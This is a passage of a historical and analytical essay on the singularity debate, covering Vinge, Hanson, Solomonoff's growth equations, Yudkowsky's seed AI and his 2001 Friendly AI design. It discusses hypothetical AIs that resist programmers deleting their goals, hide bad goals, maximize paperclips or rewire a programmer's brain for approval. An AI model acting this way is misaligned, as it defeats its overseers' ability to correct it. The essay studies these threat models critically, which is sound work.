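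The prediction about space contradicts Vinge's earlier suggestion to Kelly that the singularity explains Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations. Vinge had suggested that the aliens have become too weird to interact with. On Bostrom's view, a civilization that was filling the galaxy would be hard to overlook, however weird it was. By 1998 Vinge thought that self-destruction was a better explanation.

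Hanson argued that the goldfish analogy assumes that creatures stand on a single ladder of intelligence and that none can understand a creature much higher up. But goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims and eventually compute a very wide range of results, and far more restricted ones. Humans became general in this sense when they acquired language. Hanson noted that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything that people explain in enough detail. He saw little reason to think that people could never be taught the concepts behind a better mind or develop those concepts on their own. Groups of people can also understand and manage things that no single member can.

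This is a strong reply to the goldfish analogy, but "eventually" could mean a very long time. A person with paper and pencil could, in principle, follow every step of any computer program. But if a machine performs a trillion steps a second, a person working at one step a second would need about 32,000 years to follow one second of its work. So generality does not guarantee that people could keep up. Hanson's point survives because useful predictions seldom require following every step. A weak chess player who cannot foresee a strong program's moves can still predict with great confidence who will win.

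Hal Finney, writing on the list, accepted the animal analogy and asked what insects get right about people. Insects have no understanding in the human sense, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, including people, that works at the coarse level that matters to them. A butterfly avoids a human as a large animal, which is sensible because some humans try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and roaches have thrived by living near people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

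Finney did not discuss the limits of this example. A butterfly's instinct to flee large animals gives it no warning of insecticide or of a plow turning over its meadow. Insects have also had a very long time to adapt to large animals, while people have had no experience of superhuman minds. Some prediction is therefore possible in Finney's sense, but it may miss the events that determine whether the predictor survives.

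Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, argued against the line from *Wired*. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and observed that a prediction does not have to be certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody knew for sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to give that outcome a very high probability. The future would be completely unpredictable only if people had no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another. Nielsen found that idea ridiculous, because people can at least rule some outcomes out.

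Some of the exclusions come from physics. Relativity makes faster-than-light signals very unlikely, since they would allow messages to the past. In 1982 researchers used physics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so people can discover new limits on future technology without any new physics. There are also exclusions from computer science. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to work out a circuit's output from a description that may be vastly shorter than the circuit. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer, however intelligent, can solve this efficiently in all cases.

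Nielsen also questioned whether superhuman machines would take over every area where people care about being dominant. They might prefer some niche that people hardly use, much as humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth. He remarked that "Feynman never ran for President". Human affairs that the machines left alone would be about as predictable as before.

Nielsen acknowledged that the limits he identified were not the most interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future societies, politics or economies. The laws of physics don't determine, for example, whether people will still own anything in a world of superhuman machines. His argument refutes the claim that the future is "completely unknowable", but it doesn't answer most of what a worried person would want to know.

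### Vinge's reply

Vinge gave ground. He reduced his position to two points and repeated them several times during the discussion:

1. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge called this the mild form of his claim and found it very credible. He said his intuition still favored the strong form, but he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by an enormously more complicated unconscious. It would then seem rather like a human with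 extraordinarily good intuition, which people can imagine.

Vinge also conceded a point to Nielsen. He recalled having suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that any goal humans can state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" stopped many intelligent people from thinking further, and quoted Anders Sandberg's remark that it ended inquiry the way "the Will of God" does for Christians. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to bother speculating. Vinge did not rebuke them, but wrote that he liked such speculation himself and that, in a soft takeoff, it would be "a matter of life and death". His reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can see past the singularity.

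One dispute was about who would find the future unknowable. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban 2024), an interview recorded in 2008, Vinge said that Moravec had raised this with him in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He said the transition would be smooth to anyone taking part, and he intended "to ride that curve". Mike Lorrey made a similar case on the list, describing the singularity as a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent. Vinge accepted on 19 September that a person who became superhuman would see it that way, but he doubted that it would still be the same person. An embryo grows into a child by continuous steps, and he thought it odd to describe this as the embryo moving its horizon. His answer shifts the question from knowledge to personal identity. Neither that answer nor Moravec's smooth curve helps people who stay as they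 are.

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied, since Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and he thought most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants a billion years from now might be very difficult to imagine. But Vinge expected changes that large within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted to know why.

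He got a list of scenarios. Vinge divided the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, and on 15 September ranked his scenarios from most to least probable, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", meaning large numbers of small processors linked in a network.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond present software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
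3. Intelligence amplification.
4. "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one huge organism, probably with a very gentle takeoff.

Vinge rated the last two of the four scenarios as equally likely. He gave no probabilities, so the top scenario might have had a 60% chance or a 20% chance. Good's single ultraintelligent machine is not among the four, although Vinge still considered AI a route with a high possibility of a hard takeoff.

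Vinge later defined a hard takeoff as one lasting a few hundred hours, and then as perhaps less than 100 hours. To make this seem less absurd, he reminded Orban of the Slammer worm, malicious software that by his recollection reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world in about 20 minutes. The worm is good evidence that finished code can spread through a network very fast, but it copied itself without becoming more intelligent, so it is no evidence about how long the improvement in a hard takeoff would take.

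### Hanson gives up

On 16 September, after reading the ranking, Hanson (1998) conceded in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a concept and an analysis specific enough to keep a discussion focused. As far as he could now tell, "singularity" just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but that these were not part of the concept and Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

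Hanson was right about the two-point version. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against either point, because a "plausible eventuality" may never happen and nobody had a scale for how understandable past advances had been. Vinge's 1993 dates were easier to test, but he had left them out of the definition. He was also more comfortable with scenarios than with theories. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised an audience of programmers not to accept "a single grand projection" and presented the singularity as one of four possible futures.

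None of this refuted Vinge's forecasts. A forecast can be true even if its central concept is vague, and Hanson had given up on getting an argument out of Vinge without showing that one failed. Vinge's retreat from "completely unknowable" also didn't weaken the case for Good's explosion, since a runaway in machine design could happen even if it were perfectly intelligible.

Yudkowsky had already told Hanson that Hanson was asking the wrong question. Hanson had confined the debate to Vinge's concept because "singularity" had otherwise become "all things to all people". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that his own question was about "Earth's Singularity", and that facts about Earth were easier to get at than facts about Vinge. In a message that Hanson quoted on 11 September, Yudkowsky called Vinge's paradigm correct but too abstract, and said that a debate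 needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". He wrote that without one, people would only be "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. He proposed a model of how one particular kind of AI would develop, and was already posting parts of it to the list.

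## Seed AI: a program that improves itself

The model that Yudkowsky offered the mailing list in 1998 began with an earlier page of his, *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced the page on 18 November 1996 in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He wanted to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and to explain "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity". But in 1998 he also published *Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", which is about life after Vinge's singularity. He was still revising the earlier page in May 2001, the date of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*.

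### Researchers who speed up

*Staring into the Singularity* opens with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when computer-based AIs do the research? The blogger Laurel Papworth quotes Yudkowsky's answer in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). Speeds double every two years of work, and the years that count are subjective ones, as the researchers experience them. AIs that think at human speed therefore take two years to double their own speed. The next two subjective years take them one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on:

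2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After twenty doublings, the AIs think about a million times faster than people. Two minutes of the four years remain, and infinitely many more doublings must fit into those two minutes. "Singularity" here means the point where the formula gives infinite speed.

The series raises the speed only at the end of each doubling. If the speed rises continuously instead, its growth rate is proportional to the current speed. This is the hyperbolic Y² equation with a larger constant, and the speed becomes infinite after about 2.9 years.

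The result holds only if every part of the research speeds up along with the thinking. Suppose each new generation of chips also takes three months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. The doublings then take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, nine months and so on, and never less than three months. A thousandfold gain takes six and a half years, and growth approaches an ordinary exponential, which is still extremely fast but does not reach infinity at any date. Hanson doubted even that progress keeps pace with thinking speed, which was one of the points in dispute in 1998.

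Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021 from the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. The calculation assumes that somebody will know how to write a mind as soon as the hardware can run one. He later called the series an illustration rather than a forecast, and wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power.

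### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on mechanizing inductive inference, had published a similar calculation eleven years before. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of human ability, with c = 1 at the start. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R for yearly spending on the machines. Two equations connect them:

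dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

By the first equation, the community grows by whatever machines the budget buys. By the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years. To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A c x and divide by the first, which gives dx/dc = A c/R. Integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and the first equation becomes

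dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because c is squared, growth is hyperbolic for any positive budget. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), c becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff thought the middle case realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later, in 2025. An annual budget of $10 million would then give R = 0.1. Starting from 2025 on those figures, the community doubles in 5.3 years, grows tenfold in 9.8 years and grows a hundredfold in 10.9 years, about six weeks before the infinity, which would come in about 2036.

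He did not believe the infinity would actually occur. He wrote that infinities like this one in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He still expected growth of at least a hundredfold. He also thought software might cause delays, since a general theory of problem solving could take one to fifty years to develop.

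Solomonoff's machines become more numerous and cheaper, and those in Yudkowsky's series become faster, but the machines don't become better thinkers in either model. Solomonoff's growth could also happen across a whole industry with thousands of owners, since his equations contain only the total number of researchers and their cost.

### What counts as a seed AI

Max More, the Extropian philosopher, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastically superintelligent machines would follow immediately. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised in the 1998 discussion. He tried to list the properties of a self-improving AI that would settle the question, and realized they needed a separate page. On 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) posted a temporary version, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, which was about half finished. Two years later, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman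 AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the rewritten page with the sentence "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001. The last and most careful text in the series is a book chapter written in 2002 and published in 2007.

In that chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He had written earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), that a seed AI begins "dumber than human". It redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

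A mind that is only fast does not meet the definition of seed AI. The researchers in the four-year series end up having the same thoughts as before, a million times faster, and they need not understand how their own minds work.

An optimizing compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into efficient machine instructions, does not meet this standard either. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler, but the faster one makes exactly the same improvements as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky argues that the compiler changes the instructions but not the program's design.

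Learning programs are a harder case, because they do get better at their tasks. Yudkowsky separates any process of improvement into an improver and the content that it improves. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the improver stays about the same. His example is human culture, in which knowledge grows exponentially because it makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains acquiring it have hardly changed in 50,000 years. A program that learns by a fixed method is also weakly self-improving. In a *strongly* self-improving process, better content makes the improver more intelligent. A seed AI is supposed to work like this, and Yudkowsky knew of no process in nature that does.

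He argued that nobody can predict the speed of the process from the history of culture, because the improver changes. The process might be slower than exponential at first, while the AI is still stupid, and faster later.

Later definitions left out part of Yudkowsky's account, in which human programmers do most of the work for a long time and self-improvement contributes little until the system already has some general intelligence. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, for example, describes a program that rewrites its own code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky told the mailing list in February 2002 that the work of building a seed AI would probably be 80% creating general intelligence, 10% making it improve itself and 10% making it Friendly, which meant giving it good goals.

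In 1999 he thought the best existing example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Its rules of thumb could modify one another, and it had done things in games and chip design that no person had done before. Solomonoff had been less enthusiastic about it in 1985, because Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself. If Solomonoff was right, EURISKO was weak at improving itself, the ability that defines a seed AI.

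### Advantages over a brain

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to outdo people at improving minds because it would have access to its own workings. It could read its own code, record every step it executed and replace parts of itself. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot inspect their own neurons, watch a memory form or decide to wire a skill differently.

Yudkowsky suggested that a seed AI could have a "codic cortex", a module that perceives the structure of a program as directly as people perceive shapes. He compared human programmers, who have no such module, to painters who lack a visual cortex and have to work one pixel at a time. He thought that an AI with a codic cortex might program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

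More hardware can also make a program more capable. According to *Levels*, the part of the brain most involved in planning grew about sixfold in the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result could expand its hardware even faster by raising money and renting a machine hundreds of times larger.

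Yudkowsky's most interesting argument is that there may be good designs for minds that evolution could never have reached, so there is no reason to think the brain is close to the best one. Evolution can build something complicated only if each step is useful on its own. He imagined five genes that are all needed for an eye, each present independently in 20% of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have all five and be able to see, so natural selection would have almost no opportunity to favor the combination. A programmer, however, can write five new parts that are useless separately and install them together. Evolution also hardly ever reorganizes what it has built. The genetic code uses 64 "words" for 20 amino acids and a stop signal, and changing the meaning of one spare word would damage nearly everything already written with it.

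Yudkowsky also expected AIs to pool their abilities. People solve hard problems in groups because nobody can build one big human. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Solomonoff had made a similar point in an afterthought to his paper, preferring two experts in one head to two experts in a room. Such merging, like Good's idea of machines that act as one, would help an AI match the whole team that built it.

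Nobody had built such a mind, so this was a list of possibilities. Yudkowsky conceded that real AIs would not necessarily inherit the advantages of ordinary programs, since a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. He also listed human advantages, including some hundred trillion synapses working in parallel and a design that has worked for a very long time. Access to one's own code is useful only to a mind that can understand it. A brain surgeon, for example, can reach a patient's brain but cannot rearrange it to make the patient more intelligent.

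### Stall or takeoff

*Singularity Analysis* contains Yudkowsky's first account of how a seed AI might improve itself. He describes the AI by three quantities. *Power* is its hardware, *efficiency* is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, and *intelligence* is the result. Power stays roughly fixed over days or weeks, but a more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

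Whether self-improvement continues depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. Suppose that an improvement of one unit leads to a further improvement of r units, which leads to r² units, and so on. If r is 0.9, the gains add up to ten units and the process dies out. If r is 1.1, they add up to more than 1,100 units after fifty rounds and are still growing. Yudkowsky called the first outcome a bottleneck. He used "Transcend Point" for the point where gains become large enough to sustain themselves. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to assuming that r stays at 1 or above.

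Yudkowsky expected r to change as the AI improved. An AI that understands only small pieces of its code can tidy them until there is nothing left to tidy, while one that understands its whole architecture can give itself new abilities. He therefore predicted a long bottleneck when further progress required understanding the architecture, followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and rapidly pass it. The snap would end only when the AI was intelligent enough to build new industrial technology quickly. *Human AI to superhuman*, his message to the list on 7 September 1998, gives the same prediction.

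He then argued on More's behalf that because all humans have roughly the same intelligence, there might be a universal bottleneck at that level, and AIs might stop there too. He answered that genes, not human intelligence, wire human brains, through a process that understands nothing, so we can't infer what a mind that redesigns itself would do from the fact that people have stayed at one level. This answers that inference well, but it provides no evidence that such a mind would keep improving.

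The amount of hardware could also change the outcome. Yudkowsky considered a first seed AI so badly written that it needs a hundred times the power of a brain to reach human ability. If it then learned to be as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence would take up 1% of its hardware, and the other 99% would be free for further improvement. In his opposite case, the code is more efficient than the brain from the start, and the AI reaches human ability on a tenth of a brain's power. It then has no spare hardware and no easy efficiency gains left, so it could stay at the human level for years, and More would be right during that time. Yudkowsky thought ten years was the upper limit, but gave no calculation for it.

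*Levels* is more cautious about the beginning of the process. At first the AI only speeds up code. Later it improves small parts of itself, as judged by simple measurements that the programmers supply. Then it takes over a large share of the work, though the programmers still have nearly all the important ideas. In the last stage Yudkowsky lists, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. A system can also get stuck early, finding its improvements by something like brute search. If each improvement takes twice as much computing as the last, thirty of them take about a billion times as much as the first.

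Self-improvement becomes open-ended only when the AI can continue without the programmers. By the time it has made all the improvements it can see, it must be intelligent enough to see new ones. Yudkowsky compared this to a ladder on which each rung must bring the next within reach, and to a row of dominoes. The outcome depends on how the dominoes are arranged, and an observer can learn very little about that from the force of the first push.

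He wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended improvement begins or how fast it would go afterwards, but he was confident that AI would not stay near the human level for long. He argued that people are only the first species clever enough to ask the question, so a limit exactly at their level would be a remarkable coincidence, especially for machines with such different hardware. This is a good argument against a fixed limit at the human level, but it doesn't count against gradually diminishing returns, which could slow an AI down somewhat below that level or far above it without any coincidence.

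Yudkowsky also thought it would be "biological chauvinism" to say that people could build a human-equivalent AI but that this AI could never improve its own code. J. S. Hall later pointed out a gap in that reasoning: a human-level AI might well be able to create another mind at its own level, as its makers did, but it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky still reported that nobody had formally modeled how smarter agents produce even smarter ones. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who wrote in 2010 that this "might be the most important and hardest problem to crack".

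### Built by hand or trained

Yudkowsky imagined programmers designing a seed AI part by part. In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), he set two first goals for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The parts should work in isolation, and then all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. Nothing about this thought would be spontaneous, because the team would have planned it exactly in advance.

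He had little hope for simpler methods. In *Levels* he blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence, and he included neural networks among the methods people had hoped would provide it. He thought that, with enough computing power, neural networks could learn any problem where small adjustments lead steadily to better answers, but he did not think this would produce general intelligence.

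The AI systems of 2026 came from the approach Yudkowsky rejected. Their developers write a fairly short training program and run it on enormous amounts of text and other data, which produces abilities stored in billions of numerical weights that no person wrote. Yudkowsky's condition about computing power mattered a great deal, because networks could learn to solve far more kinds of problems when they had far more computing power. Good's 1965 guess, a large artificial network that learns through reward and punishment, was closer to how these systems work.

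A trained network's files contain the training program and a very long list of numbers, and the network cannot easily tell which numbers do what. To improve itself substantially, it would usually have to help design and run a new round of training, which takes much more time and hardware than editing a program. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would be well suited to programming. Networks learned to program very well from human examples, without a hand-built codic cortex, and AI companies now use them in their own research.

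His plans had begun to change much earlier. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. He wanted volunteers around the world to develop the core software openly and a new industry to grow around it, with a seed AI finished by 2010, or preferably 2005. After his Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a notice that much of the document was obsolete. The institute now planned for a private research team to build the seed AI, because better theory might have made the problem cheaper to solve, though nobody had tested that theory by building anything.

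Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Of the texts on seed AI, only *Levels* dates from after 2001.

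## Friendly AI: why the first system's goals would decide the outcome

Yudkowsky did not always think that the makers of a seed AI had to give it good goals. In his comment for the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, by which he meant a runaway cycle of minds improving minds. He said that if the choice was "Us or Them", he was with "Them". His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", and he called the year a target date rather than a prediction.

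Yudkowsky could not work out what was ultimately good, but he argued that superintelligent beings would be better at working it out, more likely to act on it and better able to bring it about. Creating them was therefore the best thing to aim for in the meantime. If they exterminated humanity, he thought, they would have reasons so compelling that any human raised to their level would agree. He admitted that this assumes moral questions have true answers. If morality is arbitrary and comes from evolution, he wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong".

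He also thought it dangerous to impose goals on an AI, since a goal like "serve humans" would fail if the AI came to count robots as humans. If an AI's goals rested only on its own reasoning and the reasoning failed, it would have no goals left and would stop. Vinge strongly sympathized with Yudkowsky's comment and was wary of it for that reason. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

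In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky turned his attitude into a creed for activists. He described a Singularitarian as someone who believes that a singularity, meaning greater-than-human intelligence, is possible and desirable, and who works to bring it about.

Bostrom had taken almost the opposite view in the 1998 discussion. He thought it a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt against its purpose and choose a worthier one. Such a revolt might be a law of human psychology, though he doubted even this, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He thought one could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

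Yudkowsky soon changed his mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality. It led him to think that he could make a Friendly AI, one whose goals are good for humanity, just by building a powerful self-improving process and letting it run. He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, an age he reached in September 1999, so the change came within about a year of the *Principles*.

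### From a fast takeoff to the importance of goals

By the following summer, the goals of the first self-improving AI had become his central problem. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a document of nearly book length, expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent very quickly and then to develop nanotechnology as fast as physics allowed. It would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. The argument that links this picture to danger has six steps:

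1. A self-improving AI passes the human level so quickly that people have no time to find and fix its mistakes.
2. By then, no other AI, company or government is strong enough to restrain it.
3. It keeps the goals it has and resists attempts to change them.
4. Greater intelligence does not by itself give it good goals.
5. With so much power, it ruins the future if its goals leave out most of what people care about.
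6. So the goals it starts with settle what happens to everyone.

Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he also wanted to plan for one as a precaution. A cautious engineer designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, while a cautious accountant forecasting its revenue assumes half the expected traffic. Similarly, a design that keeps an AI Friendly through a takeoff of a few hours should also work if the takeoff lasts years. A failure in an AI that controls a city's traffic might endanger a few million people, but even a 0.1% chance of killing the six billion people then alive amounts to six million expected deaths. These are good reasons to prepare for a fast takeoff, but step 1 requires evidence that one will happen, which they don't provide.

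A slow takeoff would not guarantee safety either. People can correct a slowly improving AI only if they notice that something is wrong, and Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI with bad goals could hide them.

Step 2 depends on whether the takeoff would be local, the main point Yudkowsky and Hanson disputed. If many AIs of similar strength existed, the future would depend on how they traded, bargained and enforced agreements. The goals of the first AI might then matter little more than those of the hundredth. Yudkowsky replied that one unFriendly AI among millions could still do severe damage. If so, the goals of every AI matter, which differs from the conclusion in step 6.

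Yudkowsky illustrated step 3 with an AI that has three goals and is certain that all of them are right. Its programmers want to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops the programmers, but only the first two if it lets them proceed. Judged by its current goals, stopping them is better. The AI can reach this conclusion without fear of death or resentment, and the same reasoning would lead it to keep its goals when it rewrites its own code.

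Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called the point elementary: a friend who wants to turn himself into someone who would hurt you is not your friend. He noted that it might not apply to people, who have competing drives and perhaps no top goal. It does apply to a machine with a clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom thought this was a good reason to build superintelligence that way. Step 3 therefore depends partly on how the AI is designed. An AI with a jumble of habits instead of a top goal might drift as it changed itself, and its starting goals would then have very little effect on the outcome. Nobody could count on that drift ending well. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed self-modification without a stable target, such as directed evolution, among the easier ways to wipe out the human species.

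The main objection to step 4 is Yudkowsky's own 1998 argument that more intelligent beings are more moral. If they are, the first AI's starting goals matter much less. The objection requires that moral truths exist and that any machine that learned them would act on them. Yudkowsky had asserted the second point in 1998 without arguing for it. By 2001 he still thought an objective morality was possible, but he had a clearer idea of what it would require. One would have to be able to explain the meaning of life to a rock, using a chain of reasoning that would give goals to a mind that had none. He knew of no such chain. He wanted an AI that would recognize an objective morality if it found one and would otherwise stay Friendly.

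Bostrom granted in 2003 that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, but held that its designers would still choose its original motivations. He and Yudkowsky argued that it would be reckless to rely on a universally persuasive moral argument, which seems right, though neither showed that such an argument is impossible.

Other critics expected an AI to become selfish or rebellious. Human selfishness is a complicated product of evolution, and Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance of appearing in a program by itself. This is a good answer to fears of resentment or ambition, but it does not rule out conflict, because the AI with three goals resists its programmers without being selfish.

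Step 5 could lead to disaster even if nobody wanted one. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom used paperclips as the example instead of park benches. A superintelligence whose top goal was to make paperclips would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He described two more likely ways to fail. The builders might make a machine that serves only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a serious mistake in the goal system.

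In 2004 Yudkowsky gave examples of such mistakes. If programmers press a reward button whenever an AI pleases its users, the AI may fill the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward. If they train it to make people smile, it may fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had suggested something like the second method in 2001. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* recounts his argument with Yudkowsky about it, which began in 2006. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. But even a perfect detector of human smiles would accept smiles that the AI had produced by force.

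A harmless-looking goal becomes dangerous here because the AI can always achieve more of it by using more matter and energy. A machine whose goal was only to build one park bench and then switch itself off would probably do little harm. Step 5 is therefore plausible for open-ended goals, but much less so for modest ones.

### The design of 2001

If an AI protects its goals, its makers seem to have only one chance to get those goals right. Yudkowsky thought programmers would almost certainly make errors, so he tried to design an AI that would want people to correct its goals.

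The design starts with one top goal, Friendliness, which he called the supergoal. Everything else the AI wants is a subgoal, valuable only because the AI predicts that it will lead to Friendliness. To show how a subgoal gets its value, he described an AI that wants a loud noise. It has seen lightning followed by thunder, and is 80% confident that flashes of light cause noise. If they do, noise should follow a flash 95% of the time. With the noise worth 100, flashing its own monitor is worth 76. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Its confidence that flashes cause noise falls to 17%, and the value of another flash falls to about 16. The subgoal lost value because the prediction behind it failed, without anyone having to punish the AI or edit its goals.

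The same rule applies to self-improvement. Programmers should tell the AI why they want it to improve itself, which is that a more capable Friendly AI could do people more good later, rather than add self-improvement as a second top goal. If the AI found that an improvement would make it less Friendly, that improvement would have no value to it. Friendliness does not have to overrule the other goals in this design, because they have no value apart from it.

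Next, the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a possibly mistaken hypothesis about something outside itself. Suppose it thinks that a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and that the description has a 90% chance of being correct. The plan then has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI therefore has a reason to look for mistakes in the description, and cutting itself off from its programmers would make them harder to find. If the programmers try to delete a goal, the AI treats this as evidence that the goal was a mistake, rather than as an attack on something it knows to be right.

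The programmers' typed statements are evidence of the same kind. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 90% sure some action is Friendly. It believes the programmers would correctly label an unFriendly action 90% of the time, and would wrongly call a Friendly action unFriendly only once in 10,000 times. If they type that the action is unFriendly, the probability that they are right rises from 10% to 99.9%. If they type nothing, the AI's confidence in the action rises from 90% to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

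The AI can trust its programmers only so far, because they are the ones telling it that they are reliable. If it independently estimates a 0.2% chance that they are deluded about everything they tell it, nothing they type can make it more than 99.8% sure. If they exaggerate, and one in five of the statements they call 99% certain proves false, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Yudkowsky warned that a deliberate lie could do far more damage, because an AI that discovered it might doubt everything the programmers had said, including their reasons for it to be Friendly.

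Uncertainty alone would not make the AI safe. In one imagined dialogue, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. When he tries to correct it by making his approval part of the goal, the AI concludes that its real goal is to satisfy him and prepares to rewire his brain. It now tries to maximize his approval instead of using it as evidence of what is good.

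To prevent this, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to trace its programmers' words and code back to the intentions that had produced them. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen deletes the *q*, because it came between the intention and the result. An AI should treat a mistake in its own goal system in the same way, and rewrite itself as its makers should have written it. He called this "causal validity semantics". The AI's code would have no more authority than anything else the programmers told it, so writing a craving for ice cream into the code would have a lasting effect only if telling the AI to crave ice cream would have worked just as well.

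This is also why he expected its goals to survive when it rewrote itself. Anything that programmers impose from outside may disappear in a later version, but an AI will restore a feature that it has its own reasons to want. For example, a young Friendly AI could see that new, untested AIs sometimes go wrong, so it would want people to be able to inspect its thoughts and would help them build the tools to do so. It would also judge whether each redesign would produce a Friendly AI, and reject any that would not.

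Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular, because the goal system judges changes to itself. The circularity would protect bad goals just as well as good ones. An AI that had mistaken its programmers' approval for goodness would approve of redesigns that kept the mistake. So the programmers would still have to get a core right at the start, including the AI's ideas about what counts as evidence and whose intentions matter. If the design worked, it would usefully reduce how much they had to get right on the first try. Nobody had built any of it, and he called his conclusion about the last part "very tentative".

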